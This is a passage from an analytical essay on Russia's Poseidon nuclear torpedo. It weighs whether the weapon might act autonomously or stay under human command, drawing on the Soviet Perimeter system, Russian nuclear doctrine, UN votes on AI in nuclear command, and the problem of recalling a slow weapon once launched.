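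Russia's attitude to delegation may still be different. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian air force general who said in 2012 that Russia could field a crewless nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Such a bomber is closer than Poseidon to what Depp and Scharre fear, because it would return from its missions, but a remark about an aircraft decades away is not much of a commitment. Horowitz also lists France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia may have refused because of its relations with the West rather than its views on automation, but its absence from the list is more direct evidence of its attitude to delegation than a crewless torpedo is.

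### Perimeter

Perimeter is the best precedent for this reading of Russia because it gave machines a part in deciding who could order a nuclear launch. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it from interviews with former Soviet officers. Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command. It would then wait for a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, for an order to stop. If none came, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could launch communications rockets that would fly across the country transmitting launch codes to missile silos.

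In this account, people make the final decision, but by then the system has already judged that a nuclear attack has taken place and that the leadership is probably gone. It has also bypassed everyone normally in the chain of command between the leaders and a fairly junior officer.

Accounts of Perimeter conflict. Some former officials said the Soviet Union explored and perhaps developed such a system but never deployed it, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said it was active but did not make clear how much of it was automatic. In Horowitz's shorter 2026 description, the system itself fires the rockets after transferring authority, which would leave the people in the bunker with less to decide. Depp and Scharre report that senior Russian officials described Perimeter as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved".

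According to the former officers, the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. This may explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret from the Americans, which would have made little sense if the aim had been to frighten them.

The Soviet Perimeter system gives some support to the claim that Moscow accepts risks that Washington does not. The United States also automated the sending of launch orders, in a system that came online in 1968, but a person had to start the process. Perimeter is weaker evidence that Russia would let Poseidon attack without a human order. The Soviet Union feared that one attack would kill everyone able to order a reply, which is about as strong a reason for full automation as any state could have, yet by most accounts it still left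 the last step to people. If today's Russia thinks the same way, it would probably require a human order before a waiting Poseidon could attack.

The duty officers may not offer much protection. Depp and Scharre warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American missile attack, partly because it showed so few missiles. In 2003 American Patriot air defence crews trusted their equipment and shot down two friendly aircraft. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would have little to go on except the system's own report, and might well trust it as the Patriot crews trusted their equipment.

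### Why Russia might take more risks

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a country's willingness to automate its nuclear forces may depend on whether it expects them to survive a first strike. A state that is confident they would survive has little to gain from automation and a lot to lose from an accident. A state that fears for its forces may accept that risk in return for faster warning, vehicles that can stay out longer, or retaliation that does not depend on its leaders surviving. Horowitz applies this to Russia in 2026, adding that Moscow sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, may like machines that let a few loyal people control more of the force.

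The hypothesis is sensible and fits both Perimeter and Putin's complaint in 2018 that American defences could make Russia's missiles useless. Hecla and Kemp report that experts see no imminent collapse of Russia's ability to retaliate, but Russian leaders could wrongly fear one, and the hypothesis depends on their fear.

Poseidon is weak evidence that insecurity leads states to automate their nuclear weapons, however. A state that feared missile defences would want an underwater weapon whether or not it trusted software, and simple guidance would be enough. Poseidon also does little to relieve Russia's wider insecurity. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it cannot reach inland command centres or missile fields, and they expect it to improve Russia's deterrent only marginally. Horowitz calls the link between insecurity and automation an empirical question for the years ahead, which seems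 right.

CSIS's *The Nuclear-powered Cruise Missile*, an essay that Ryan Kuhns of the US National Nuclear Security Administration wrote after Putin's 2018 speech, asks whether Russia, if it will test a missile that may poison the ground beneath it, would also overlook the problem of controlling advanced AI to get a military advantage sooner. Kuhns also wonders whether the possible collateral damage might be part of the missile's appeal. He poses these as questions for further study, and he is writing about Burevestnik. He mentions Poseidon only once, for its reported yield.

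The comparison has some merit. At least five Russian nuclear workers died in 2019 in an explosion during the recovery of what Hecla and Kemp believe was a Burevestnik with a reactor aboard. An organisation that runs such risks with reactors may also be careless in testing software. But radiation from a test mostly harms workers and people living nearby, whereas a nuclear weapon that acts without orders takes power away from leaders. A ruler could easily tolerate the radiation risk and still refuse to give up control of the weapon. The United States also developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Project Pluto, and tested a full-scale engine in the open desert. Hecla and Kemp say it dropped the project because Congress saw no clear military purpose for it, not because of technical problems.

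### The argument in 2026

The same analysts have recently put less emphasis on Poseidon. Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their argument in a June interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. Asked whether other nuclear powers were showing more or less restraint than the United States, they began with "modest progress", citing China's agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz still cites Poseidon, and treats Russia as "a large caveat" to his expectation that most countries will avoid crewless nuclear systems that reduce their control. He also says there is controversy over whether the weapon exists, which is more doubt than the evidence of a programme now warrants.

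Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that Russia might automate nuclear launch to threaten its neighbours. They cite Perimeter as the precedent. They mention "underwater drones" only in a list of new Russian weapons meant to get around missile defences.

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automating a nuclear launch makes a threat more effective. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some read that people would control the launch, others that it would be automatic. The public was 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when the launch was automatic. Members of parliament did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, but they were nine points more willing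 to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that governments may be tempted to bluff about having an automated launch system.

This gives Russia a reason to encourage talk of an autonomous Poseidon whether or not the weapon is autonomous, and the slide shown on television in 2015 suggests that Russia uses it to frighten people. Yet Putin has called Poseidon only "unmanned", and a threat of automatic attack can frighten the other side only if they know about it. His restraint is only weak evidence against the idea that Russia has handed the weapon any part of the decision to strike, because the Soviet Union also kept quiet about Perimeter.

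## The case that it is a retaliatory weapon under human control

Analysts who see Poseidon as a very long-range torpedo tend to claim both that Russia would use it only to retaliate for a nuclear attack and that people would decide to launch it. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence. Perimeter, for example, existed purely for retaliation but automated part of the process. The bombing of Hiroshima was a first use of nuclear weapons, and people made every decision that led to it.

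### Getting past missile defences

Most outside analysts broadly accept the reason Putin gave in 2018 for developing Poseidon, which was to counter American missile defence. Bendett (2021), in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, says the new nuclear weapons are meant to get past present and future American defences and guarantee a second strike. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Kyiv Independent that the point was "to show that Russia could still retaliate".

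Starchak (2026), in *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, writes that Russian planners worried the United States would strike first with accurate non-nuclear missiles and then use its missile defences against whatever Russia had left. A few dozen American interceptors could not stop a full Russian attack of more than a thousand warheads, but they might stop a handful left after a first strike. Poseidon would avoid the interceptors by travelling underwater.

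The obvious objection is that Russia can already retaliate without Poseidon. Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, said in 2018 that Poseidon did not change the strategic balance, because Russian missiles could already reach American cities. Dmitry Stefanovich, an analyst at the Russian Academy of Sciences, agrees that Russia's existing missiles are enough "both today and tomorrow", but presents Poseidon as protection against defences that may be built later. Michael Kofman, whom Lemmer quotes, thought improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper".

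Kofman's point shows that Poseidon may be a poor purchase, but countries do make poor purchases, and it could still be meant for retaliation. Alvira (2022), in *Russia's novel strategic weapons*, summarises research by Hanna Notte and four colleagues that suggests why Russia went ahead with it. They found that Russia's new weapons also served national prestige and offered side benefits to industry, and that most of them built on unfinished Soviet projects, perhaps to recover some of the money already spent.

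### Slow, and confined to the coast

Poseidon's limitations fit retaliation much better than a first strike. A country that strikes first wants to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, but American missile silos lie hundreds of kilometres inland. Poseidon would also need days to arrive from Russian waters, and H I Sutton doubts that it could sneak into a port without warning. These faults matter much less in retaliation, because a port can still be hit two days later. Russian media have reported a planned total of 30 Poseidons on four submarines, which would be enough to attack every large American port.

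Lemmer, citing Notte and colleagues, gives "deep second strike" as another name for a third strike. He concludes that Poseidon is useful for revenge, but not for limiting damage to Russia or de-escalating a war. IGCC's *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean* makes the same point in more favorable terms, saying that the new weapons strengthen Russia's deterrent without threatening America's.

Stefanovich also thinks a deep second strike is the more likely use. He mentions that Russia could instead send several Poseidons on patrol to show an opponent its own vulnerability, but considers this much less in keeping with Russian practice. His reasoning has a gap, however, because he describes a Russian force that relies on firing its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. A torpedo that arrives days later adds little to that plan and would matter mainly if the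 plan had failed.

### Reasons to doubt that it is only for retaliation

Lieutenant Commander Joshua Portzer of the US Navy argued in a 2020 article for the US Naval Institute that Poseidon could be a first-strike weapon. According to Lemmer, Portzer had in mind a surprise attack on a naval base such as Norfolk or San Diego, which would "catastrophically cripple" the American navy. Poseidon can hit only coastal targets, but these include naval bases, and its slowness matters less if nobody knows it is coming.

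Portzer's scenario is possible, but it is hard to see why Russia would choose Poseidon for it. Such an attack would leave the American silos and the missile submarines already at sea intact, and either could destroy Russia in reply. Russia could also hit Norfolk in minutes with missiles from a submarine offshore, with less risk that someone would hear the weapon on its way.

The anti-ship role is a more serious problem for the retaliatory reading, partly because it is official. According to Alvira, Notte and colleagues think that Russia may have conceived Poseidon to discourage American missile defence, but that its description has since shifted towards a "multipurpose system" that would also fight ships and submarines. Sutton points out that the threat of all-out retaliation, which deters attacks on cities, might not deter a nuclear attack on ships at sea. So Russia might use Poseidon first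 if it were losing a conventional war. Horowitz and colleagues think confidence in the weapon could make Russian leaders more inclined to try this, though fear of such an attack might also restrain the West.

It is doubtful that Poseidon could find an aircraft carrier. If it could, it would be a weapon for fighting a war as well as for retaliation. A human commander could order either use.

The Atlantic Council reports on a group of experts who mostly attributed Russia's new weapons to real fear for its deterrent and a wish for great-power status. They also raised the possibility of "de-escalation" strikes, which are limited nuclear attacks meant to frighten the other side into stopping. Horowitz and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that Poseidon would be used this way, at least against targets on land. A country that wants a war to stop would be unwise to devastate a large stretch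 of coast, because the victim would probably retaliate in kind.

### Could it be a bluff?

In 2018 PISM reported that Russian émigré experts and many analysts of Russian politics believed Poseidon did not exist. They pointed to the staged look of the 2015 slide, Russia's shrinking funds for expensive weapons and its growing use of nuclear threats. The Soviet Union had exaggerated its arsenal before. At a 1955 air parade it flew the same group of bombers over Moscow several times, and in 1965 it passed off mock-ups of a missile called the GR-1 as a real weapon. PISM itself thought it highly likely that Russia was developing the technology.

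The bluff theory was already weak by then. PISM notes that news of the weapon had leaked from the Pentagon in 2015 before the slide appeared, so American intelligence did not learn of it from Russian television. In Romeo Squared's *Kofman's look at Putin's new weapon announcements* (2018), Kofman recalled that many people thought the slide was a publicity stunt until the weapon appeared in the American Nuclear Posture Review. Lemmer writes that US intelligence had counted at least 11 tests.

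The October 2025 test is weak evidence that Poseidon is not a bluff, because the only public evidence for the test is Putin's word, and a government that was bluffing would also announce successful tests. The submarine Khabarovsk is much better evidence, because Russia spent more than 11 years building it before launching it and probably would not have done that for a bluff.

PISM reported another theory, that Poseidon is a cover story for a different weapon, such as a missile on the seabed or a drone that hunts submarines. Khabarovsk does not rule this out, because a submarine with very large launch tubes could carry other things, and Stefanovich expects the Poseidon carriers to carry other underwater drones too. But a secret second use for the submarines would not mean that Poseidon is fake.

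A milder doubt about Russia's claims remains. *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities*, an article from the US Army War College, compares Russia's claims for two other new weapons, the Kinzhal and Tsirkon missiles, with their performance in Ukraine. Russia had called them impervious to missile defences, but they were not. The article concludes that Russian comments about Poseidon probably also contain some disinformation or self-deception. That seems right, though it applies more to Poseidon's speed and stealth than to its existence.

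### Who gives the order

The best public evidence for human control is Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin approved on 19 November 2024. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), states that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It also calls for centralised command over the use of nuclear weapons, including those outside Russian territory. That clause probably refers to Belarus, where Russia has said it keeps nuclear weapons, but read literally it would also cover a Poseidon in the Atlantic. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* stresses that nothing in the document makes nuclear use automatic and that the decision would depend on Putin's calculations.

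The same doctrine weakens the claim that Poseidon is only for retaliation. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing the border. The doctrine does not reserve any particular weapon for retaliation.

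The doctrine is limited evidence of human control. It does not mention Poseidon or AI, and it does not explain how the president's order would reach a weapon or what would happen if the president were dead. Soviet leaders could have signed the same sentence while Perimeter was running, on the grounds that they had made the decision by switching it on.

Russia does practise human authorisation. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities* reports that Russian forces openly rehearsed authorising a nuclear launch in an exercise on 22 October 2025, six days before the Poseidon test. But the exercise used missiles and bombers already in service.

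Russian officials have said little in public about AI and nuclear decisions. At a Moscow conference in June 2024, someone asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. He said it could, thanks to recent work on deterrence, Reuters reported. In the reported remarks, he did not say who or what would decide to launch.

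In December 2025 Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demanded, in the United Nations summary, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives the result as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Russia's vote is weak evidence that it rejects human control, because the nine included the United States, Britain and France, all of which have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions.

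A government can oppose such a resolution because it dislikes international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes roughly this American objection to a companion resolution on military AI. Russia's vote is therefore weaker evidence about its plans than its failure to make a similar promise.

### What a crewed submarine adds

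Starchak says that carrying Poseidons on submarines makes them "less autonomous". Until launch, people guard the weapon, notice faults, and receive and check the order, and they can hesitate. In October 1962, while American ships were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba, its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Arkhipov's intervention is reassuring, but it is alarming that the captain apparently did not need Moscow's help to fire. Nobody outside Russia knows whether a Poseidon crew could launch without a code from Moscow.

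If the country's leaders had died, a crew could still decide whether to retaliate, so the decision would not have to be left to a machine. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters, kept aboard the missile submarines, that tell their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Russia could give similar instructions to the captain of Khabarovsk. Delegating the decision to a captain has its own dangers, but Poseidon's software would play no part in it.

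Poseidon's slowness also supports the case for human control. One of the main arguments for automation is that leaders who fear losing their missiles on the ground may have only minutes to decide whether to fire them. They have no such reason to rush a weapon that is already hidden at sea and will take two days to arrive. As long as they and the submarine survived, they could wait to find out whether the attack was real and who had launched it.

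No command procedure for Poseidon is public. Russia would naturally copy the one it already trusts for its missile submarines, but whether it has done so is uncertain. Lemmer notes that Belgorod belongs to the Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, a secretive intelligence and special-missions organisation that is separate from the navy and answers to the defence ministry. An order to launch a Poseidon might therefore take a different route from an order to launch a missile.

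### The problem of recall

Even if a person orders the launch, the long journey creates a problem that a missile does not have. Horowitz and colleagues calculated Poseidon's travel time to New York at 70 knots from the Denmark Strait (between Greenland and Iceland), Bear Island (between Norway and Svalbard) and near Bermuda. Their distances appear to be in land miles, whereas a knot is one nautical mile an hour, so their times are probably about 15% too long. The last column corrects for this.

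| Launch point | Distance to New York | Time given by Horowitz and colleagues | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 miles | 41 hours | 36 hours |
| Near Bear Island | 4,000 miles | 57 hours | 50 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 miles | 10.5 hours | 9 hours |

The correction makes little difference to the argument. Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon from near Bear Island on Monday morning and agrees to a ceasefire that night. If nobody can recall the weapon, it still destroys New York on Wednesday. Nobody can recall an intercontinental missile either, but it lands before talks could get anywhere. A bomber may take many hours to reach its target, but its crew can turn back.

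Russia's leaders could warn Washington and reveal the weapon's route so that the US Navy could try to destroy it. But the navy might fail, and the Americans might take the warning for a threat or a trick. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a strike already on its way would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to the war. Launching from near Bermuda would shorten the wait to nine hours, which is still a long time in a nuclear war, but it would bring the submarine closer to American defences.

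A recall system for Poseidon would help only if the signal reached the weapon. Poseidon could not receive a signal at full depth, so it would have to rise at set times to check for one, which would make it easier to find. The war might also have already destroyed the transmitter. Unless the weapon sent a reply, which would reveal its position, Russia's leaders could not know whether the recall had worked, and they could tell the Americans in good faith that they had called off the strike when they had not.

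A recall function would also increase the risk of hacking, and an American who obtained the recall code could order the weapon to stop. Russia wants a retaliation that nobody can block, so it has a strong reason to leave out the function.

Russia could instead make Poseidon wait for a final order. American nuclear bombers worked roughly this way in the Cold War, flying to a set point and turning back unless they received a coded instruction to go on. If communications failed, a Poseidon with this rule would not attack, whereas one that needed an order to stop would carry on. The rule would be much safer, but Poseidon could not retaliate if an enemy first strike had killed everyone able to send the order. Lemmer listed recall as an open question in 2022, and Putin's account of the 2025 test did not answer it.

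Even if AI played no part, a president could personally order the launch for reasons that were sound at the time and regret it a day later, with no way to stop the weapon. The simplest precaution would be to keep Poseidon aboard the submarine until Russia's leaders were sure they would still want the strike two days later, but an enemy might find the submarine while they waited.
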